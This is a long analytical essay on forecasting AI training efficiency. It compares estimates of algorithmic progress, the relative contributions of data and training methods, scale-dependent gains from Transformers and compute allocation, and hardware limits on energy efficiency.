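The ranges mix 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, and MIRI's range applies to its overall judgement of 20-fold. The two estimates from Ho's 2024 study are the closest match for forecasting training loss, since the others are based on images, benchmark scores or prices. A value between 1.4 and 2.0 is a reasonable summary of those two estimates for 2012 to 2023, though the true uncertainty is wider.

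### Better text or better methods

A rate of this kind includes every improvement other than added compute, including better training text. Ho and colleagues say that their 2024 model can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. The Epoch AI review now suggests that better data accounts for more of the gain. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. The review credits this argument to Beren Millidge, who points to the shift from barely filtered web pages to text that developers select or generate for the tasks they care about.

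An experiment published in September 2026 tested this by controlling methods and data separately. The experimenters chose one openly documented training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with changes to the optimiser, the normalisation of signals inside the network and the representation of word order. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from a web scrape.

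All runs used the same tokeniser, and budgets ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so the experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. For each combination, they calculated how much less compute it needed than the 2019 baseline to reach the same score.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Over six years, these reductions correspond to a γ of 0.59 for data and 0.31 for methods. Data therefore accounted for about two thirds of the efficiency doublings when each factor changed separately.

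The experimenters report that the two gains together cut compute 1.57-fold a year, which comes to 15-fold over the six years and a γ of 0.65. If the gains had multiplied, the cut would have been 44-fold. They describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. That test used a smaller budget and a single run for each combination. Effects that add in benchmark scores also need not multiply as compute savings, since a score doesn't necessarily rise by the same amount with every doubling of compute.

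A joint γ of 0.65 is less than half of Ho's. The largest of these models used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and some methods may help only at larger scale. Others, such as changes that keep long runs stable, make large runs possible but save no compute on small ones. The benchmarks also suited cleaned English web text. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse on them than the OpenWebText of 2019, though it may be better for a model meant to read such material.

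The result also does not transfer directly to Ho's 2024 study. Training on text that resembles exam questions can raise a model's multiple-choice score a lot while barely improving its prediction of Wikipedia articles. Data may therefore explain a smaller part of the improvement in loss than of the improvement in benchmark scores.

### Whether gains from data can compound

Lu's equation holds only if efficiency keeps doubling, and filtering data can't sustain that indefinitely. If only 5% of the tokens in a web scrape taught a model anything useful, a perfect filter would cut the compute needed 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, and no later filter could add to that. At the experiment's rate of 0.59 doublings a year, developers would use up the whole gain in a little over seven years.

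Filtering also reduces the supply of text while growing compute raises the demand for it. Keeping 5% of a 30-trillion-token scrape leaves 1.5 trillion tokens, about enough to train Chinchilla and a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3. A developer with a larger compute budget must then repeat text or accept worse pages. The experimenters expect large models to benefit less from strict filtering, both because of this shortage and because large models have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. Most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same web archive.

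New text does not have this limit. Developers pay specialists to write problems and solutions, build simulated software for models to practise on, and generate text with existing models. But a set of chemistry problems mainly improves a model's chemistry, and the next subject needs another set, whereas a faster optimiser reduces the cost of training on every subject. Progress from new text therefore depends on continued spending, which is already large. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars, according to Epoch AI.

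Text written by models is the most plausible way for gains from data to compound, since a better model can write better text for its successor. If a larger model writes the text, some of the apparent saving is compute spent on that model, which is usually not counted, as with distillation. Gains would genuinely compound only if a model could write text from which a successor of the same size learned more than the model itself had. This seems easiest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. The September 2026 experiment did not test synthetic text.

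Gains from methods are not guaranteed to continue either, but they do not depend on a fixed stock. With constant physical compute and κ = 0.154, halving the excess loss would take about 21 years if only the methods part of the experiment's gains continued, at 0.31 doublings a year. At Ho's rate of 1.43 doublings a year, it would take four and a half years.

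## Efficiency that depends on scale: the LSTM and Transformer experiments

Ho's 2024 formula ties efficiency gains to calendar time. It assumes that a method which halves the compute needed for a small run also halves it for a large one. If some methods save more in larger runs, they will seem to improve every year as budgets rise, even when nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They concluded that most of the efficiency gain since 2012 came from two changes that save more compute at larger scales.

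### Replacing one part at a time

The first experiments were ablations, each of which replaced one part of a modern model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The baseline was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and the target loss was 5.3 nats, the lowest that every variant could reach.

| Part of the model | Older and newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
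|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (how the network represents word order) | sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalisation (rescaling of signals) | after each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | layer norm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule (how step size changes during training) | several, including cosine decay | under 1.05 |
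| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

Each of these changes saves less than half the compute, and the gains are generally smaller than those reported in the papers that introduced the methods. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts designs, which are hard to train at this size. For these designs, they used an efficiency gain of at most twofold, based on other studies.

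They then checked whether the separate gains multiply. Reverting the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and schedule together produced a model close to the original 2017 Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute, but the measured factor was only 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so these four changes explain nearly all of the shortfall.

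Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting an old engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than in the car it was built for. Parts of a training method also suit one another. For example, the Adam optimiser works well for Transformers, but the developers of the best LSTMs mostly used other optimisers. The size of the effect is uncertain because the measured figures come from fitted curves. In individual training runs, the gain from the four changes was 2.7 and the gain over the LSTM was 5.9. With either set of figures, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total.

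A 21.7-fold gain is 4.4 doublings, while a 7.9-fold gain is only 3.0. Any model that adds doubling rates could overstate the total gain in the same way, including Lu's γ, which adds four. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment on training text, found a similar shortfall when it combined newer recipes with newer text.

### LSTMs and Transformers at increasing scale

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of what it has read. At each step, learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add. A Transformer instead compares each token directly with all the earlier ones in its window and gives more weight to those it scores as more relevant. It therefore doesn't have to compress a long passage into a fixed number of values, which is one plausible reason it would gain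 more from scale.

Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found exponents of 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, and changing the optimiser from SGD to AdamW made little difference.

A difference in exponents produces a scale-dependent gain. Suppose excess loss is a₁·C₁^(−κ₁) with the old method and a₂·C₂^(−κ₂) with the new one. Setting the two equal and solving for the ratio of the compute budgets gives

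C₁/C₂ = (a₁/a₂)^(1/κ₁)·C₂^p, with p = κ₂/κ₁ − 1.

If the exponents are equal, p is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. For LSTMs and modern Transformers, p is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so the gain grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. For the 2017-style and modern Transformers, p is only about 0.04. The next table applies the formula to the published fits. Because those fits are rounded, the larger figures are rough.

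| Compute of the modern Transformer (operations) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a 2017-style Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 91 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁰ | 540 | 1.6 |
| 10²² | 3,200 | 2.0 |

Only the first row is close to the scale of the LSTM runs.

Earlier evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers also had the steeper curve. But a 2022 comparison of several designs, including hybrids of LSTMs and Transformers, found little difference in how loss fell with data. Many theorists expect the exponent to depend mainly on the training text.

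### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The second scale-dependent change is Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to Kaplan's advice on model size. Under Kaplan's rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's rule raises both about threefold.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute Kaplan's rule requires by putting its model sizes and token counts into Hoffmann's law. Under Kaplan's rule, the excess loss due to limited data falls only as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or about C^(−0.076), and eventually makes up most of the excess loss. With the best split of compute between model size and data, excess loss falls as C^(−0.154). By their formula, a developer following Kaplan's rule wastes almost no compute at 10¹⁹ operations, near the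 scale of Kaplan's experiments, but uses 3.4 times the necessary compute at 10²² and 18 times at 10²⁴. They also offer a simpler approximation, proportional to C^0.508, for runs above about 10²³ operations, but it is too low at that scale, giving a factor of 3 instead of the full formula's 7.

Developers may have wasted less compute than this in practice. For GPT-3's budget of 3.1 × 10²³ operations, the rule calls for about 500 billion parameters, which Hoffmann's law implies would use 11 times the compute needed. OpenAI gave GPT-3 175 billion parameters. At that size, the budget allows 300 billion training tokens, and the law implies that GPT-3 used about three times the compute it needed.

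### Rebuilding the historical gain

To compare these results with Ho's 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated each gain to the compute that notable models used in each year. The total gain by 2023 is 3,360-fold, a little less than a sixth of Ho's figure. That is 11.7 doublings since 2012, or 1.06 a year. The switch to Transformers and the correction to Kaplan's rule account for 88% of those doublings. The remaining 12% is a factor of about 2.7, the product of the gains from the four later changes (1.33) and mixture-of-experts designs (2).

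The total efficiency gain depends heavily on the size of the training run. Epoch AI points out that the compute trend used here reaches only about 10²³ operations in 2024 and 2025, while GPT-4 had already used 2.1 × 10²⁵ by 2023. At GPT-4's scale, the published curves imply a gain of around 60,000-fold over an LSTM with the same methods.

The missing factor of 6.5 could come from improvements that the experiments omit, such as better text and better tokenisers. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, much closer to Ho's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that this left suspiciously little for other improvements, such as techniques that let models handle longer passages. The lower total weakens that objection, but it also means that the two scale-dependent changes explain less of Ho's estimate than they first seemed to.

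### Yearly progress without new ideas

Suppose a method's gain over an older one grows as C^p, where C is the compute of the run that uses it. If developers' compute grows by a factor m each year, the gain grows by m^p each year, even if the method never changes. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of modern Transformers rises about 63% a year in Gundlach and colleagues' projection. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year,

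p = log 1.63/log 4.1 ≈ 0.35.

The value p = 0.35 is slightly below the 0.39 implied by the fitted exponents, which would give a gain of 73% a year. If compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, p = 0.35 would give an apparent efficiency gain of about 15% a year (1.5^0.35 ≈ 1.15), and if compute stopped growing, there would be no gain.

A model that multiplies a compute trend by an independent efficiency trend leaves out this dependence on scale, because it assumes that efficiency improves 63% a year however fast compute grows. While compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the independent and scale-dependent models can't be told apart, because both predict that effective compute grows 6.7-fold a year. But if compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, after five years the independent model predicts an 11.5-fold efficiency gain, while the scale-dependent model predicts only a twofold gain. The independent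 model therefore overestimates effective compute almost sixfold in the situation where a forecaster would most want to rely on efficiency.

The same problem arises in Lu's equation. Suppose power is constant and better chips double operations per joule every two years. Compute then grows by half a doubling a year, and a method with p = 0.35 adds only 0.17 doublings a year. Using the historical 63% directly would add 0.7.

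Not every gain works this way, so a more realistic model needs two terms. If γ₀ is the rate of gains that are equal at every scale, the total rate is

γ = γ₀ + p·log₂(m).

If 0.71 of Ho's 1.43 doublings a year came from growing compute, γ₀ is the remaining 0.72. With compute growing 1.5-fold a year, γ would then be 0.92, about a third lower than the historical rate. The figure of 0.71 is only a guess, because Ho's data contain no direct measure of p.

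In their 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues used a capability scale that assumes better methods raise capability equally at every training budget. They tried to test this assumption by comparing progress at small and large fixed budgets. Their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year, with no clear rise towards the larger budgets. The highest rate was at about 10²³ operations, but each budget group contained only three to ten models, and they concluded that they had too little data to settle the question.

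### Progress relative to which method?

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design, trained with increasing amounts of compute. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency rises 63% a year. Compared with ordinary dense Transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the yearly rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second shows whether anyone has improved on the Transformer.

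For a forecast that starts from current models, the Transformer's exponent of 0.093 already includes its advantage over LSTMs. Effective compute measured in LSTM terms grows as C^(1+p), and raising this to the power −0.067 gives C^(−0.093), the Transformer's own scaling law. Adding the 63% annual trend counts the advantage twice. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year for five years, excess loss would fall to 52% of its starting value under the Transformer's law, or to 41% with the extra trend.

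*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models progress with a single yearly coefficient, also interprets the result as an increase in the scaling exponent. It argues that including this increase wouldn't change its conclusions about how smaller developers catch up with the largest ones. But the distinction matters for forecasting loss over time, because a higher exponent brings no further efficiency gains when compute stays constant.

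The zero rate depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies that contradict this. One estimates a sevenfold gain over dense models at 10²² operations, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute. Gundlach and colleagues now acknowledge that newer methods of scaling the number of experts may be scale-dependent, although these methods fall outside the period they studied. If so, progress relative to dense Transformers is above zero, but much of it still depends on larger compute budgets.

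### From small models to large ones

The main weakness of the experiments is their small scale. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and the largest Transformer had 29 million, and the team did the final runs in three days on eight GPUs. Epoch AI notes that applying the results at 10²³ operations means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, and that the way efficiency gains depend on scale could change over that range.

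Small errors in the exponents have large effects over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction. With the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. With the coefficients held fixed instead, which also changes the losses at the scales they measured, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in every case. The estimate of 3,360 is therefore rough, but the conclusion about where the gain came from is more robust, provided that the difference in exponents is real.

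That depends on whether the comparison was fair to the LSTMs. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network and found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones. Dropping a standard technique against overfitting also lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But the team found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years tuning Transformers. The training setup may also have favoured the Transformers, which could learn from the full window of 128 tokens, while the LSTMs could learn only from dependencies of at most 32 tokens. Better LSTM settings could reduce the gap or change its slope.

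The experiments also did not test the effect of training text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, though the researchers behind it claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. The September 2026 experiment found a larger effect from text. It also found a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes, considerably more than the 1.33-fold gain from the four changes here, but it covered more changes and used benchmarks instead of loss.

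Some gains may shrink with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps small runs but that with enough compute it's best not to filter. Epoch AI mentions an OpenAI researcher's remark that many ideas look good in small experiments but not in large ones. For these methods p is negative, so measuring them on small models overstates their value.

### Progress at a fixed budget

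Reproducing an old model is a way to test separately how much efficiency has improved without larger runs. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for roughly $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small training program, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software tuned to the hardware 2.5 and better text 8. This breakdown is guesswork by someone with no experience of training language models. If it's roughly right, the algorithms, software and text together gave a 100-fold gain in seven years at a fixed level of performance, or almost one doubling a year.

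Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a similar figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall, between 2019 and 2026, in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. That would be 1.35 doublings a year, but training time also falls when chips get faster, so part of the gain may come from hardware. They add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in compute, which shortages of power or capital could slow.

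These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all progress since the Transformer came from larger runs. They fit the ablations better if most of the gain came from text and software, which the ablations did not cover. Epoch AI also notes that recent models became more capable over a year in which training compute grew little, and it considers better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods.

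Using figures from the paper's first version, Forethought estimates that efficiency between 2017 and 2025 doubled about every 7 months at the compute notable models actually used, but only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. Even the gain at constant compute came almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Forethought infers that a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI progress more effectively than earlier proposals assumed, because fewer efficiency gains would erode the cap. But it doesn't conclude that future progress at constant compute must be slow. Today's larger compute budgets may have made it worthwhile to pursue methods that nobody could usefully test before, so the record at 10¹⁸ operations may be a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10²⁷.

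### Reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction stops in 2023, before reasoning models became common. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

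This gain probably depends on scale. A model that never solves a problem gives the training process no success to reinforce, so the method does little for very weak models. Forethought also reports that small models stop improving at much lower levels than large ones. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, much as the Transformer did for pre-training.

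Nobody has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning varies with scale, and Forethought calls the evidence suggestive. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages, each of which affects the result. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may also be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which has no agreed measure. Forecasters therefore have no reliable value of p for reinforcement learning, even though it has probably contributed more to recent progress than any other method.

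## Chips, number formats and electricity: how long hardware gains can last

Lu measures efficiency per joule, so using the relative-loss equation requires an estimate of how quickly operations per joule increase. Hardware alone raises them by about a third each year, far below the rates in Lu's faster scenarios. Larger reported gains come partly from improvements that engineers can make only once.

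### Operations per joule

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 machines and fitted trends to 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. From 2019 to early 2025, peak performance with 16-bit numbers grew 2.5-fold a year and power demand grew 2.0-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that performance per watt grew 1.25-fold a year, or a γ of 0.32.

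Pilz and colleagues' direct estimate is 1.34-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.43, which puts γ at 0.42 (0.32 to 0.52). Most of the gap is rounding. They also give doubling times of nine months for performance and 13 months for power, which equal 1.33 and 0.92 doublings a year, a difference of 0.41.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* similarly finds that the energy efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubles every 3.0 years, a γ of 0.33. The energy efficiency of computers in general doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and has doubled every 2.7 years since, so γ fell from 0.67 to 0.37. Lu's Moore-like baseline of 0.5 is therefore slightly optimistic for hardware alone.

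All these figures divide a chip's theoretical peak speed by its maximum power, so they don't measure the efficiency a training run achieves. Pilz and colleagues also had to estimate many machines' power from the number and type of chips. Comparing the leading machines at the start and end of their period gives a lower rate. xAI's Colossus had over 50 times the performance of the 2019 leader, Summit, and drew 23 times the power, so performance per watt little more than doubled in six years, or about 0.2 doublings a year.

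### What Nvidia's 45,000-fold gain includes

The 45,000-fold gain that Lu cites from Nvidia, which corresponds to a γ of 1.9, is a gain in the energy efficiency of generating text with a finished model. The investment firm BOND published Nvidia figures that show how such a number arises. They compare 2016 and 2024 chips in a hypothetical billion-dollar data centre running a large mixture-of-experts model.

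| | 2016 chips | 2024 chips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 10¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 220× |
| Power (megawatts) | 37 | 21 | 0.57× |
| Tokens per year | 50 billion | 1,375 trillion | 27,500× |
| Tokens per megawatt-year | 1.3 billion | 65 trillion | 50,000× |

Peak operations per megawatt rose about 390-fold. The remaining factor of about 125 comes from using less of the chips' capacity to generate each token. The 2016 data centre could perform about 630 trillion operations for every token it produced, compared with about 5 trillion for the 2024 data centre. The 2016 figure is enough for a model with 315 trillion active parameters. No such model exists, so nearly all of the 2016 data centre's arithmetic capacity must have been idle while the chips waited for data.

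The 390-fold rise also compares performance measured in different ways. Nvidia appears to count 16-bit operations for the old chips and 4-bit operations for the new ones, and to assume that the new chips skip half the multiplications in a network with enough zeros. Dividing by four for the narrower numbers and by two for the skipped multiplications leaves a gain of about 50-fold, or 0.7 doublings a year.

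According to Caulfield, in *NVIDIA AI Summit Highlights Game-Changing Energy Efficiency and AI-Driven Innovation*, the energy used to train a model like GPT-4 fell by up to 2,000-fold in a decade, a γ of 1.1. For generating text, Nvidia claims a 100,000-fold reduction over ten years, a γ of 1.7. The training figure is more relevant to Lu's equation, which describes training loss, but it still combines several kinds of gain.

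Claimed efficiency gains for generating text have kept growing. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* (2026) claims a millionfold gain over six generations of chips, or two doublings a year if those generations span 2016 to 2026. The company credits narrower number formats, faster memory, links between chips, software and cooling. IT Brief Australia also reports Nvidia's claim that software alone raised performance per watt up to fivefold in one month on DeepSeek V4. At that pace, efficiency would grow more than 200 million times in a year, but gains like this occur when engineers tune software for a model they have only just begun to run.

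### Transistors and instructions

Nvidia slides on the website of the US National Academies break down a 5,000-fold increase in the speed of a single chip over 12 years. Energy efficiency rose only 1,250-fold, or 0.86 doublings a year, because the newest chip draws four times as much power as the oldest.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 32 | 5.0 | Stops at one bit |
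| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | Stops when overhead is negligible |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | 1.6 | Yes, but slowly |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 1.0 | Only if networks can do without more of their connections |
| Larger chip area | 2 | 1.0 | Saves no energy |

Smaller transistors, the source of the original Moore's law, contributed about 0.13 doublings a year, and complex instructions contributed more. A chip uses energy to fetch and interpret each instruction, and one instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers spreads that energy over many operations. Once this overhead is a small part of the total energy used, spreading it further saves almost nothing.

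An earlier version of the breakdown, in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), ends with the H100 and lists factors of 16 for number formats and 2.5 for manufacturing. Between the two versions, speed rose another fivefold. Number formats and chip area each contributed a factor of two, and smaller transistors only 1.2. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt describes how Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, contrasted this with the experience of the previous generation of engineers, who could rely on transistors getting smaller and faster.

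### Moving data

Moving a number often takes more energy than calculating with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and that reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, the same energy as about 530 operations.

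This explains much of the gain in generating text. To produce one token for one user, a chip reads each active parameter and performs two operations with it, using about 270 times as much energy on reading as on arithmetic. If it serves 270 users at once, it can read each parameter once for all of them, so reading and arithmetic use equal energy. Larger memories and faster links between chips make this sharing easier. But adding more users saves progressively less energy per token, and the total saving is limited because sharing doesn't reduce the arithmetic each token needs.

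Training already reuses each parameter across many tokens, so it has less to gain, but slow improvement in memory can still hold it back. Epoch AI finds that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, which doubles every 2.3 years. Engineers must therefore keep finding ways to reuse data more often to keep newer chips busy.

The wires inside a chip present a similar problem. The energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire at a given voltage has hardly changed since 2007, so savings have to come from shorter wires or lower voltages. In the chip industry's 2022 roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates falls from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and the voltage falls from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. If wire length shrinks with gate spacing, these changes would make each operation's wiring only 1.7 times as energy-efficient in 15 years. Designs that use fewer wires per operation could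 save more energy.

### Narrower numbers

Developers have moved much of their arithmetic from 32 bits to 16, and some of it to 8 and 4. A number with fewer bits takes less energy to read from memory and needs a smaller circuit to multiply. Halving the number of bits cuts the transistors in the simplest multiplication circuit to a quarter, but the gain in peak speed on actual chips is often closer to twofold.

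Epoch AI found that each new number format took three to four years to come into wide use, so the gain lags behind the release of the chips. If halving a format's width doubles efficiency, this pace adds about 0.3 doublings a year. Pilz and colleagues' figures suggest that formats have recently contributed less. The leading company-owned machines improved 2.7-fold a year when measured at 16 bits and 3.0-fold when measured in the fastest format each machine supported, a difference of only 0.15 doublings a year.

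Four-bit formats can be halved only twice more, to two bits and then one. At the historical pace, that would take six to eight years. Developers may stop earlier, because low-precision numbers can make training unstable or reduce what a model of a given size can learn. If the loss rises, developers have to use some of the energy saved to train a larger model or train for longer.

### Utilisation and cooling

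Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, cannot exceed 100%. A critic who replied to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected figures for five training systems.

| System | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 | 39% |

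Utilization shows no clear upward trend, though keeping 32,000 chips as busy as 16,000 is an achievement. A developer at 40% utilization could gain at most a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 doublings.

Cooling offers even less. Nvidia says that a data centre with its Blackwell chips uses 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, and that its next generation, Vera Rubin, lowers this to 1.1. That is a 14% gain, and eliminating the remaining overhead would add another 10%.

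### How much headroom remains

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could eventually become. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge wires:

energy per operation = N·Q + N·c·l·V².

N is the number of transistors that switch, each charging one wire, and Q is the energy per switch. Each wire has length l and capacitance c per unit length, and V is the voltage. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing a bit at room temperature. A reliable switch needs more, so they allowed Q to range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They drew random values for each quantity from a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation.

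The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare the two, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. The remaining gain at equal precision is then about 207-fold, or 7.7 doublings. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the range is roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

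| Remaining gain | Doublings | Years at γ = 0.42 | Years at γ = 0.5 | Years at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41× | 5.4 | 13 | 11 | 2.7 |
| 207× | 7.7 | 18 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 1,040× | 10.0 | 24 | 20 | 5.0 |

At the rate Pilz and colleagues measured, the central estimate leaves about 18 years of progress from the H100, which went on sale in 2022. At Nvidia's rate for generating text, it leaves less than four years. The shorter figure is unrealistic because most of Nvidia's gain came from narrower number formats, better data reuse and software, none of which uses up this headroom.

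In BOND's figures, peak operations per megawatt rose 3.2-fold between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which were two years apart. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers contributed about a factor of two. The remaining 1.6-fold gain, equal to 0.33 doublings a year, used up less than a tenth of the headroom, measured in doublings.

The estimate depends heavily on voltage, which is squared in the calculation. Ho and colleagues allowed between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, but some engineers they cite think practical chips need at least 0.5. Fixing the voltage at 0.5, with mid-range values for everything else, reduces the headroom to about 80-fold. This removes only 1.4 doublings, or a little over three years of progress at the recent pace. The calculation also covers mainly the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, so the limit is probably lower for work that reads a lot from memory.

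Analogue chips, chips that compute inside their memory, optical connections and reversible circuits could raise the limit, but Ho and colleagues excluded them. Reversible circuits recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat, but they would require engineers to redesign chips substantially.

Lu's measure could improve more than the table shows, because it counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. Moving from 16 bits to 4 could add up to four doublings under the energy rule that Ho and colleagues used, and perfect utilisation could add another 1.3. If developers achieved all 5.3 doublings within ten years, they would contribute 0.53 doublings a year. Adding 0.42 for better chips gives just under one doubling a year, about half the rate in Lu's Hare scenario. A higher rate would have to come from sparser model designs, which Lu also counts as efficiency, or from improvements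 not listed here.

Lu's energy budget also leaves out the price of the chips, which is larger than the cost of powering them. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, while running it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

### Counting an improvement twice

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that software optimisations cannot produce steady exponential growth. These optimisations include fitting calculations to a chip's memory, dividing work among chips and using numbers with fewer bits. He thinks a careless first version might leave room for a 20-fold improvement, and that a threefold gain might still be available many months later. But if the hardware and training method stay fixed, tenfold gains every two years cannot continue for long, because the engineers are approaching a limit.

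New hardware creates more work for engineers, and Byrnes suspects that the gains from this work are double counted. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60% utilisation, then doubles their number. Communication delays reduce utilisation to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The developer now has twice as much useful compute as before the expansion, but an analyst who records a twofold gain from chips and a 1.5-fold gain from software will calculate a threefold gain. After five such expansions, the analyst's total would be 7.6 times too high.

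Narrower formats create the same risk. If a new chip is faster because it supports 4-bit numbers, and engineers adapt the training software to use them, the gain appears in both the chip's advertised speed and the engineers' list of improvements. Lu's four efficiency factors are open to this error. An analyst who takes silicon efficiency from Nvidia's 1,250-fold figure has already included number formats, so adding a separate numerical term would count their gains twice.

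Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of fourfold yearly progress contains some of this double counting. That rate would give a gain of about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible. A commenter pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2019, and Byrnes changed his wording. Amodei says that an earlier estimate of 1.68-fold a year left out efficiency and hardware, but he doesn't say whether his fourfold figure includes them. Forecasters who multiply that figure by a separate hardware trend could therefore be counting hardware twice.

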